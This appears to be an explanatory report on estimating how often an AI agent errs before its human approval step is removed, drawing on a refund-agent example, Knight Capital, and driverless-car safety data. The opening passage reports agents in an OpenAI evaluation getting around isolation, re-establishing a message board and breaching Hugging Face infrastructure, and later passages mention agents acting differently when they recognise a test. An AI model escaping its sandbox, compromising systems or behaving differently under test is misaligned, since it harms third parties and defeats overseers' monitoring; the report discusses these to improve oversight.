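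Heavy agent activity had already caused an outage of the shared service on 4 July. The agents re-established their message board on 8 July, and an OpenAI security alert flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. OpenAI had not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these evaluations. In later tests, it found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, and that the instructions and software in its ordinary product could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how often customer service agents would do anything similar.

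### Limits on speed, spending and volume

An organisation can keep some of the protection of a slow queue without approving every action. With a rate cap, it chooses the largest number of wrong actions it could accept, M, and sets the speed so that

λ ≤ M / (e × D).

If a fault affects 5% of refunds and the delay is four hours, a cap of 250 refunds an hour keeps the expected number of wrong refunds to at most 50. At that rate, the heater recall takes ten days of continuous work instead of ten hours, and the retailer has to decide whether customers can wait that long. The cap has to cover all agents together, because ten agents each capped at 250 can still issue 2,500 refunds an hour.

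A rate cap depends on guesses about e and D, while a spending limit restricts the loss even if both guesses are wrong. An agent that can pay out at most $20,000 a day can't lose more than that in a day through refunds. The limit doesn't stop the agent from sending misleading emails or cancelling subscriptions, and once wrong refunds have used up the money, customers with valid claims have to wait. The limit must also block payments automatically, which Knight's limit did not do.

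Automatic stops shorten D. The table shows the expected number of wrong actions when a fault affects 5% of them.

| Actions an hour | Stopped after 4 hours | Stopped after 30 minutes | Stopped after 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 250 | 50 | about 6 | fewer than 1 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 25 | about 1 |
| 6,000 | 1,200 | 150 | 5 |

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told responders to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is quick for a person, but in that time an agent processing 6,000 refunds an hour with a 5% error rate would make 150 wrong refunds. OpenAI plans to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases.

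A stop must be triggered by something that can be detected before customers complain. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left its system with those that had entered it. The retailer could compare refunds paid with heaters sold, and stop the agent if it refunds more heaters than customers bought. This would catch duplicate refunds but not a wrong tax rate. A stop triggered by any sudden rise in refunds would catch more faults, but it would also halt the recall. Staff also need to rehearse what to do once the agent has stopped, since Knight's improvised repair increased its losses.

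Raising volume in stages limits the damage from a new fault if each stage lasts longer than it takes to notice the fault. If refunds go from 40 to 250 an hour after one morning without reported problems, a fault that customers take a week to report will still be undetected at full volume. Knight also installed its new software in stages, but the orders that triggered the old code only began on 1 August, so the earlier stages could not reveal the fault.

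A gradual rollout can also reveal interference if outcomes are measured at each step, as Spang and colleagues suggest. If cases still under approval start to do worse as the unapproved share grows, the two groups are affecting each other. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) finds that under some market conditions the bias from interference shrinks as the treated share rises, so later stages give better estimates than the first. Spang and colleagues also propose switchback tests, which switch all traffic between the old and new systems from one period to the next. Randomising groups of related cases instead of single cases serves a similar purpose. Limits on stock or calls per minute may still have no effect until the volume passes a threshold, so a smooth run at 1,000 refunds an hour doesn't guarantee one at 6,000.

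The retailer could look for such thresholds before any customer is involved by running a load test in simulation. It would replay past requests at full speed against copies of its stock, payment and customer systems, with all its agents running at once. This could expose overselling, duplicate payments and failed calls. The test can't show how real customers will react, and it covers only the connections between systems that someone thought to copy. OpenAI had tested the isolation of its agents before July, and the agents still found ways around it.

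The test also has to stay separate from live operations. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend recovery test with artificial data, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using that data when trading resumed on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

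## What driverless cars show about removing the supervisor

Companies that build driverless cars have already made the change the retailer is considering, and much of what happened is on public record. They first test their software on public roads with a person at the wheel who can take over, and later they remove that person.

Testing a driverless car with a driver on board closely parallels an approval stage. When the test driver grabs the wheel because the software is steering towards a parked van, she rejects its action, and the crash that might have followed is never recorded. She or her company also does the routing, by choosing the roads, hours and weather in which to switch the software on, and this sets the case mix. If she presses the accelerator to clear a junction sooner, or moves a car that has stopped in an awkward spot, she makes a repair that may not be counted. Unlike an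 approver, she decides while the car is moving, so a late takeover may make a crash less severe without preventing it.

### What California's disengagement reports counted

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often their test drivers had to take over, according to the California DMV's press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026). The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, counts a disengagement when the technology fails or when safe driving requires the test driver to take "immediate manual control". Companies had to describe the circumstances, say who initiated the disengagement, and report each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode.

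Companies used miles per disengagement, a figure much like the approval rates in an agent's log, in publicity. Cruise, a robotaxi developer, announced one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles for 2020, although both Cruise and Waymo had called disengagement reports misleading, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication.

Such figures are not comparable between companies. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the rule doesn't define "immediate" or "safe operation", so each company had to judge which takeovers to report. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the data don't show what types of road the cars drove on, and that a company's technology can change within a year. The figures also leave out testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation. The California DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

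The number of disengagements a company reports also depends on when it tells its drivers to take over. Imagine two companies with identical software that would hit something once every 100,000 miles if no one intervened. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and reports 20 disengagements over that distance. The other tells them to wait, and reports two. The second company looks ten times better, but its cars are more likely to crash during testing.

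*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one case of the general mistake of treating data gathered for monitoring or compliance as if it were designed to compare systems. It is easy to make the same mistake with an approval log kept to show an auditor who approved what.

California has since dropped disengagement reports. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some of them in, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering every deactivation, including routine ones, which is broader than the rule's wording. Since the regulator's reading differed from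 the text, companies are unlikely to have all counted disengagements the same way.

Under the new rules, a takeover counts only if the test driver is responding to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. A driver who takes over because working software has misjudged a gap may therefore have nothing to report, although the decision to remove the driver depends on such takeovers. Companies must also report hard braking, which should reveal some of these cases, and their mileage in both testing and commercial service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that companies previously stopped reporting mileage and disengagements once they moved from testing to deployment.

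### How Waymo counted the crashes its operators prevented

Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Alphabet, dealt with the missing outcomes by simulating them. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, reported on 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. They added 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel, from January 2019 to September 2020. Their method had four steps:

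1. For each takeover, they ran the driving software from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, as if the operator had not intervened. They used the version installed at the time, because newer versions had benefited from the same takeovers.
2. They compared the car's simulated path with the paths that other road users had actually taken.
3. If the paths overlapped, they replaced the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, since a real driver might have reacted to what the car did.
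4. If contact still occurred, they estimated its severity from the speed, the angle and the object.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. The rest added 27 simulated contacts to the 20 actual ones. Two of those 20 had worse outcomes in simulation, so the paper counts them as simulated, leaving 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
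|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Nearly all the contacts with crossing or turning vehicles occurred only in simulation, so the actual contacts alone suggest that the main problem was other drivers rear-ending Waymo's cars, which an operator can do little about. Serious contacts were also more likely to be missing from the real record. Of the 17 with at least a 10% chance of injury, 13 were simulated.

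Operators were in the car for 46 of the 47 contacts. By this method, they prevented 27 of those 46, or about 59%. Without them, the cars would have had about 7.5 contacts per million miles instead of 3.1. The cars drove only 65,000 miles without operators, with one contact, which is far too little data to check that estimate.

The result depends on how Waymo assumed other people would behave. Waymo's own models give one fixed response to each situation, but real drivers vary in how fast they react, which can determine whether two cars collide. In one simulated head-on crash, Schwall and colleagues assumed that a driver going the wrong way late at night was too impaired or tired to avoid the collision. That assumption makes Waymo's result look worse, but a model driver who brakes faster than real ones would make it look better. The simulations also cover only a few seconds after each takeover,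 and Schwall and colleagues call them informative but not definitive.

The takeover rate also depends heavily on what counts as a takeover. Waymo's paper counted every time the automated mode disengaged, while California's rule covered only takeovers relevant to safety. If the 99.9% applies to these miles, 27 contacts imply more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles. The lowest rate any company reported in California for the same year was 76 per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*.

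### Results with nobody at the wheel

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed results cover 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compares the crash rates over those miles with human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

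About half of the contacts Waymo simulated for 2019 involved crossing or turning vehicles, but its driverless cars did not go on to have a poor record at intersections. The later results can't show whether the simulations were accurate, because Waymo had since changed its software and expanded to other cities.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body, did its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. Counting only crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, Waymo's cars had 1.28 per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than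 human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

Waymo claims that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that this comparison is too easy, since the average includes old cars without automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that partly addresses this objection. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with modern driver assistance.

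Waymo shows that a company can remove the supervisor and get good results. But the strongest evidence comes from driverless miles, which Waymo could collect only after it started removing the supervisor.

### Tesla's figures and who was in the car

Tesla sells its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software to car owners, who must watch the road and be ready to take over. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas over possible traffic violations by the software. The agency knew of 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxis Reportedly Involved In 14 Crash Incidents Since Launch*.

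*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, gives a more recent count based on NHTSA's data. It counts 950 crashes with airbag deployment between January and September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Of these, 536 were on highways and 414 on other roads.

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports 14 crashes by January 2026, when Tesla began to run some cars without monitors. The total had reached 17 by mid-May, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows*. The crash in that headline happened in April, with only the monitor in the car. Because some cars had monitors and others did not from January onwards, the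 total of 17 does not measure supervised and unsupervised driving separately.

In two of the crashes, remote operators had taken control from the software. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that they drove one car into a metal fence and the other into a construction barricade. Both cars had a monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

Tesla's newer Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over in the usual way. Electrek reported eight crashes in the two months after the service launched (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*).

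### Why miles per crash mislead

Regulators' data can't be used to rank Tesla's robotaxis against other systems by miles per crash, because companies don't have to disclose their driverless mileage, though Waymo does. Without mileage, researchers can compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, but not how often crashes happen. Raw crash counts mostly reflect fleet size. Waymo, with about 4,000 cars, reported 797 crashes in six months, according to Infobae.

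Even when mileage is available, crash rates are comparable only if the miles were driven on similar roads. Motorhead reports that the share of supervised Tesla miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. If those miles were three times as risky as highway miles, the overall crash rate would rise by 7% with no change in the software. Owners also decide when to switch the software on. An owner who drives through roadworks herself keeps those miles out of the software's record, just as the retailer's dispatcher keeps disputed refunds out of the agent's.

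The two kinds of system also have different thresholds for counting a crash. For driverless cars, the federal reporting order treats any physical contact as a crash, according to Infobae. One of the 14 early robotaxi reports concerned a Tesla that backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph. The same bump in an owner's car would not be among Motorhead's 950, because no airbag would have gone off. IIHS judged that people would normally report only 22% of 736 reported automated-vehicle crashes to the police.

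A supervisor can make the less safe of two systems look safer. Suppose a supervised car crashes once every million miles, and its driver prevents nine out of ten crashes. Without the driver, it would crash every 100,000 miles. A driverless car that crashes every 500,000 miles crashes twice as often as the supervised car, but its software is five times safer. Correcting for the supervisor requires an estimate of the share of crashes the supervisor prevents, and Waymo's 59% wouldn't apply to Tesla owners, who are not trained operators and may be less attentive.

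### Where the comparison with office agents breaks down

A driverless car has one task, and the same standard of success applies to every mile, so its miles form one long record. An office agent's cases don't combine in the same way, because the agent may both issue refunds and draft supplier contracts.

Car companies also learn about most of their failures. A collision leaves damage, sensor data and usually another driver who complains, and decades of police reports provide a human collision rate for comparison. A retailer using an AI agent has less of this information, because customers who are paid too much seldom complain and few retailers know how often their own clerks make mistakes.

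Waymo also had to predict only a few seconds of other people's behaviour. An organisation can replay an agent's rejected proposals, but a customer's response to a wrong refund is harder to predict because it may take days and depend on her mood, her bank balance and what else she has ordered.

Car companies also need a regulator's permission. California requires them to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they offer commercial service. Each test phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars. The mileage alone is weak evidence, because a car that crashed as often as IIHS's human drivers would have about an 82% chance of finishing a phase without a police-reportable crash. The company must therefore also submit a safety case, a documented argument with evidence on at least 14 topics. The law firm Covington's summary, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty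 deployment* (2026), lists seven kinds of change, including different days of operation, that require a modified permit and more test miles.

A retailer can usually replace its agent's model or add a payment tool without anyone's permission. If it does so every four months, each version handles about 33,000 refund requests. Waymo's 56.7 million miles also include multiple software versions, but every version did the same job under the same traffic laws.

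The retailer has one advantage over a car company because it can let a random sample of small refunds go out without approval. A car company can't tell its test drivers to ignore a random sample of the hazards they see.

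## How to measure more while every action is still approved

The retailer can learn much more from its existing approval stage before it lets any refund go out unchecked. Approvers still stop wrong refunds, so the measurements below add little risk for customers. They mainly take staff time.

### Blind review of raw proposals

The retailer first has to keep what the agent originally proposed. For each request, the log should include the raw proposal, any edit, the approver's reason, the rule or person that gave the case to the agent, and the information the agent had at the time. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions come from the task, the surrounding software and the model's provider, so they can be difficult to reconstruct later.

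*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system that records operators' steps on screen and whether they accept or correct each suggestion. The system later automates high-confidence actions. But someone other than the operator still has to judge whether an accepted suggestion was right.

In a blind review, independent reviewers judge a sample of raw proposals without seeing the approver's decision or edit. A reviewer who knows that a colleague accepted a refund may check it less carefully. Suppose the retailer takes all 88 proposals that approvers rejected in a month and mixes them with a random 1,000 of the 8,112 they approved. The reviewers confirm that all 88 were wrong and find three wrong refunds among the 1,000. Each approved refund in the sample stands for about 8.1 approved refunds, so the estimated number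 of wrong proposals is

88 + 3 × 8.112 ≈ 112 out of 8,200, or 1.4%.

The true number is 110. With only three errors, the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, from about 93 to 159. At ten minutes each, the 1,088 reviews take 181 hours, more than the 137 hours it takes to approve every refund.

Unlike contraction, this method doesn't need approvers who differ in leniency. It fails if reviewers make the same mistakes as approvers, because a wrong refund that both consider right counts as correct. An unclear standard can also make the agent look worse than it is. Kirgis and colleagues found that an airline customer service benchmark had understated agents' reliability over repeated attempts by nearly 50% because its tasks contained errors and ambiguities.

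For longer tasks, the retailer should sample whole complaints, because the proposals within one complaint share the same facts and often the same mistake. *One note in three* (2026) counts errors in 565 AI-written medical notes from only 142 consultations, so it similarly calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole consultations instead of single notes.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

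In a seeded check, someone occasionally inserts a wrong proposal into the approval queue. The software records whether the approver objects and blocks the action either way. Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks alongside their promotion rule but did not run any. Hsu and colleagues propose the same kind of check for banks and call it habituation testing.

Suppose the retailer plants 100 wrong refunds in a month and approvers stop 80 of them, a catch rate of 80%. In the same month they stop 88 of the agent's own wrong proposals. The estimated total is

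wrong proposals stopped / catch rate = 88 / 0.80 = 110.

With 100 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%, which puts the total between 101 and 124. This range is narrower than the one from the 1,088 blind reviews, and the method adds only 100 approvals plus the time to write the planted cases. But the estimate is reliable only if approvers catch planted and real errors equally often.

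It also requires that the 88 rejected proposals were really wrong. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tests an AI program that looks for mistakes in published research, and measures both its false alarms and the mistakes it misses. People reviewed the issues the program had flagged in 60 papers to see which were real. Separately, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into copies of papers, and the program found about 60% of them.

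A rejection should count as a catch only if the approver noticed the planted fault. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test in which automated checks on scientific code stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. One reviewing component rejected 46 of them, and its stated reason named the planted defect in 44 of those cases. The test also included 69 changes without a planted defect, which helps measure false rejections.

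If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimated total is too low. In the table, the agent makes 110 errors and approvers catch 90% of planted errors.

| Catch rate for real errors | Real errors stopped | Estimated total | Estimated number missed | Actual number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99 | 110 | 11 | 11 |
| 80% | 88 | 98 | 10 | 22 |
| 60% | 66 | 73 | 7 | 44 |
| 40% | 44 | 49 | 5 | 66 |

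The more real errors approvers miss, the fewer the retailer thinks they have missed.

Airports have long used planted errors. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one airport detected 88% of the inserted threats. The researchers then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images.

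By these ratings, 34% of the images were unrealistic. The share was 65% for threats placed on loose items in a tray and 8% for those placed in bags. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others lay where no attacker would put them. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88% probably overestimates how often screeners detect real threats. The scores can still be used to compare people, because screeners who find more of the inserted threats also do better on a certification test. A retailer could likewise use planted errors to see whether approvers get worse during a shift, even if the measured catch rate overstates how many real errors they catch.

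To make planted refunds realistic, the retailer can copy real mistakes, as the astrophysics test did for 11 of its 65 defects. But if it copies only mistakes that approvers caught, it will plant the kind they are good at catching. Mistakes first discovered through complaints or audits are better models. Some planted mistakes should be omissions, such as a proposal that refunds only one of two returned items. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information.

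Planting errors can make approvers more alert. Adding 100 wrong refunds to the agent's 110 nearly doubles the share of wrong proposals in the queue, and airport screeners detect threats less often when threats are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a related effect in an AI reviewer, which checked more of a draft when its instructions gave a higher error rate, though the experiment did not test people. More alert approvers should catch more of both the planted and the real errors, so the estimate for that month can still be right. But the measured catch rate would be too high for the months before planting began.

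Approvers may also resent or fear the test. Many airports require extra training for screeners who miss too many projected threats. Approvers who expect to be punished for a miss have a reason to learn what planted cases look like. Hsu and colleagues say that such testing needs labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse. They also list as an open question whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

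### Two approvers on the same proposals

A retailer can use capture-recapture to estimate how many errors its approvers miss, without planting errors for them to find. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) discusses a version that the mathematician George Pólya proposed in the 1970s for errors in a text.

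Suppose two approvers separately check the same 3,700 refund proposals. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 24 in common. The first approver therefore found 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If she found 80% of all errors, her 40 imply a total of 50. With a and b for the two approvers' counts and c for the number in common, the formula is

estimated total = ab / c = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

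Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, and both missed an estimated four. The standard error of the estimated total is about three, so the number missed could easily be zero or ten. At a minute per refund, the second check adds about 62 hours.

Klazar proves that the estimate is close to the truth when there are many errors and the two people find them independently. The proof is very conservative, requiring about 12,000 errors to guarantee an estimate within 20% of the truth at least 95% of the time for approvers who catch 80% and 60% of errors.

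The larger problem is that the estimate assumes the two approvers find errors independently. Suppose the agent made 50 further errors on orders paid by gift card, and both approvers learned the same wrong rule for these orders, so neither finds any of these errors. The counts are still 40, 30 and 24, so the estimate is still 50, although the true total is 100.

More generally, suppose there are m errors, and the approvers' chances of finding error i are pᵢ and qᵢ. With many errors,

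ab / c ≈ m × (average of pᵢ) × (average of qᵢ) / (average of pᵢqᵢ).

If the same errors are hard for both approvers, the average product of their detection rates is larger than the product of their average rates, and the estimate is too low. In the gift card example, the approvers find 40% and 30% of errors on average. The product of these averages is 0.12, but the average product is 0.24, so the estimate is half the true total.

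Training the two approvers differently makes shared blind spots less likely but doesn't rule them out. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors and all the systems together found 93. Litvak reports that the systems' findings were only partly correlated, so adding reviewers helped, but no combination found the seven deletions.

The estimate can also be too high if one approver is good at spotting fraud and the other at spotting tax mistakes, because they then find few of the same errors. False alarms also raise it. If each approver also objects to ten correct refunds, and they object to different ones, the formula gives 50 × 40 / 24 ≈ 83 errors. A third person therefore has to confirm each error before anyone counts it.

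### Shadow runs on cases that people kept

The methods above cover only requests that the agent receives. To learn about the 1,800 hard requests that staff keep each month, the retailer can use shadow runs, in which the agent's actions have no real effect. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, calls them the most important discipline in its 90-day plan for a first agent. According to the guide, shadow runs should reveal missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations and corrections that employees make unnoticed. The guide does not report measurements from the plan.

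Suppose the retailer runs the agent on a random 300 of the 1,800 requests. Reviewers judge the agent's proposal and the clerk's decision side by side without knowing which is which. If 75 of the agent's 300 proposals are wrong, its error rate is 25%, with a confidence interval from 20% to 30%. At that rate, the agent would make about 450 errors on all 1,800 requests, and its overall error rate would be 5.6%. Reweighting the approval record would have given an overall rate of 3.8%.

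The reviews take about 50 hours at ten minutes per request. Counting how often the agent and the clerk disagree would take less time, but that rate can differ from the agent's error rate because staff also get some hard requests wrong. If the agent is wrong in 25% of cases and the clerk in 8%, they could disagree in 17% to 33% of cases, depending on how often they make the same mistake.

A shadow run has to start from the facts as they stood when the request arrived. Otherwise, if the clerk has already paid the refund, the agent can see the answer in the order history. The agent also can't phone the customer, as the clerk may have done, but reviewers can still use its questions to judge whether it would have escalated the right cases.

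Shadow runs work less well for long tasks, because the agent has to see a result after each action it chooses. Showing the agent the result of the clerk's action would amount to correcting it, and someone would have to simulate the result of its own action.

### Replaying a task without the correction

When an approver corrects step 4 in the handling of a complaint, the retailer cannot tell from the log whether the agent would have noticed its mistake at step 6. The retailer could find out by restoring a copy of its systems to their state before step 4, running the agent's original action in that copy, and letting the agent continue. Waymo did something similar when it simulated what its cars would have done if the operators had not taken over.

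Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark around this idea. Their agents work in a simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders, correct stock figures and send emails. A program checks the final state against the correct one, down to the cent. For each failed run, they proceed as follows:

1. They show another AI model the whole run and ask it to replace one action.
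2. They repeat the run up to that step and confirm that every result matches the original exactly.
3. They carry out the replacement action and let the original agent continue alone, five times.
4. They do the same with the agent's original action, again five times. They call this the placebo.
5. They subtract the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the replacement.

The result, called causal repair, is the improvement due to the correction. The placebo is just as useful to the retailer, because it shows how often the agent would have succeeded without help.

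In one run, the agent failed because its email to a customer was missing or incomplete. When a model replaced the email with a better one, all five continuations of the run succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Another model changed the refund one step earlier, and none of the continuations from that change succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund. An approval log would show both changes as corrections, even though the second led to fewer successes.

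Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failed runs. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. No model succeeded on five of the runs. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's original action from a random step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

Canale and Soulis picked persistent failures, so their 27.7% is not a general recovery rate. They kept a run only if the agent succeeded in at most one of five replays from its first irreversible action, such as a refund. The average success rate from that point was 3.5%. Part of the gap between 3.5% and 27.7% may come from selecting runs that did badly by chance in those first replays. The starting point probably affects the recovery rate too, so a retailer should replay from the steps its approvers corrected.

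Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs step by step without knowing which would fail. This is closer to an approver's position. The supervisors' interventions raised success on the failing runs by 31 to 46 points. The supervisors also intervened in one to eight of 25 runs that were likely to succeed anyway, with almost no effect on the outcome. In an approval log, these interventions would count as errors by the agent.

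To apply this to its complaints, the retailer could replay 100 randomly chosen corrected steps five times each, with the approver's correction and comments removed. If the agent finishes the task properly in half of these replays, its recovery rate is about 50%, give or take ten points. An agent that gets 98% of steps right would then complete between 70% and 79% of 30-step tasks alone, compared with 55% if it never recovered. The calculation assumes that the agent recovers equally often from errors that approvers miss.

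One replay per correction would give a noisier estimate. When Canale and Soulis tried a stronger agent, it failed repeatedly on only three tasks, and in replays of those runs it succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time.

Their study covers one simulated business, and 41 of its 62 failures came from a single small model. They could also restore their environment exactly, which few companies can do with their payment, stock and customer systems. Building copies of those systems may be the largest cost of the method. If the provider has updated the model since the original run, the replay tests a different agent.

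### What full approval still leaves unmeasured

A replay needs a substitute for the customer. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how a company tests customer service agents with simulated customers. The software supplies artificial results for the agent's tool calls, and the agent chooses its own next step, so mistakes that build up over a conversation can appear before any real customer is involved. The company still ran a live experiment afterward, because it could measure outcomes directly only in real use. For example, a simulated customer may accept a refund that is $20 short when a real one would dispute the charge with her bank.

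Other computer systems can also respond differently from their copies. A payment service may time out after sending the money, so an agent that retries pays twice. A copy will include this fault only if the people who built it knew about it.

The retailer also cannot observe how higher speed and volume would affect its customers and live systems, because refunds still go out only as fast as people approve them.

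The retailer also learns little about what the agent does after its own mistakes in real cases, because approvers stop most of them before they take effect. A replay can test the agent's next steps in a copy, but the agent may behave differently if it recognises the copy as a test. Hsu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for agent benchmarks.

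## Letting a random sample of actions run without approval

Replays and shadow runs miss some real consequences, because a person still approves every action that reaches a customer. An unsupervised holdout can measure them by letting the agent handle a random sample of refund requests without approval.

Approvers and dispatchers select cases for reasons that often relate to how well the agent will do, and many of those reasons never reach the log. A random draw has no such connection. Let T be 1 if the draw puts a case in the holdout and 0 if it doesn't, and let L be the loss if the agent handles the case alone. If chance alone decides T, then

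E[ L | T = 1 ] = E[ L ], averaged over all eligible cases.

Because the holdout cases are drawn at random, their average loss is an unbiased estimate of the average loss if the agent handled every eligible case alone, at least while the volume of unapproved work stays low. Unlike reweighting the log, this method works even if approvers know things that the log doesn't record. It fails if a clerk can look at a drawn case and swap it for an easier one.

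### A holdout for the refund agent

The retailer could proceed as follows:

1. **Define the eligible actions.** It includes refunds, which it can correct later, and excludes steps such as closing an account. Software applies this rule before the draw, so nobody can drop a case for looking difficult.
2. **Cap the value.** No refund above 300 dollars enters the draw. For simplicity, assume that all 10,000 monthly requests are below the cap.
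3. **Draw at random within each type.** The software picks 400 of the 8,000 easy requests and 200 of the 2,000 hard ones, including hard ones that staff would normally keep.
4. **Let the agent finish the case.** It works with the instructions and tools it would have after promotion. If the task is a 30-step complaint, the draw has to cover the whole complaint, because an approver who came back at step 5 would stop errors from compounding.
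5. **Measure the outcome before repair.** A reviewer judges each action as it stood when it took effect, and the retailer then waits for late complaints.
6. **Stop at a preset loss.** Approval returns for every case if wrong refunds in the holdout have cost, say, 3,000 dollars.

Suppose the agent gets 4 of the easy requests and 30 of the hard ones wrong. Easy requests are 80% of the work and hard ones 20%, so the estimated standalone error rate is

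0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%.

The variance of the estimate is the sum of w²e(1 − e)/n over the types, where w is a type's share of the work, e is its error rate and n is the number of cases drawn from it. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.5% to 5.1%, or 1.3 percentage points either way. A plain random draw of 600 requests would have included only about 120 hard ones and widened the interval to about 1.5 points either way.

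Another way to get the same estimate is to weight each case by one divided by its probability of selection. An easy request had a 1 in 20 chance of entering the holdout, so it stands for 20 requests. A hard one had a 1 in 10 chance, so it stands for ten. The 34 errors therefore represent 4 × 20 + 30 × 10 = 380 errors in 10,000 requests, or 3.8%. Dividing 34 by 600 without the weights gives 5.7%, which is too high because a third of the sample is hard, compared with a fifth of all requests.

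Stopping early affects the estimate. If the retailer tests one type of request and stops at the tenth error, on the 200th case, 10/200 tends to overestimate the error rate slightly because the last case is always an error. Using 9/199 removes the bias. A more serious mistake is to check the results every day and promote the agent as soon as they look good, since each check is another chance to be misled by a lucky run. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) develops estimates and confidence sets for agents that stay valid when the decision to stop depends on the data.

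### What a run without failures can rule out

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations on more than 30 patients without complications.

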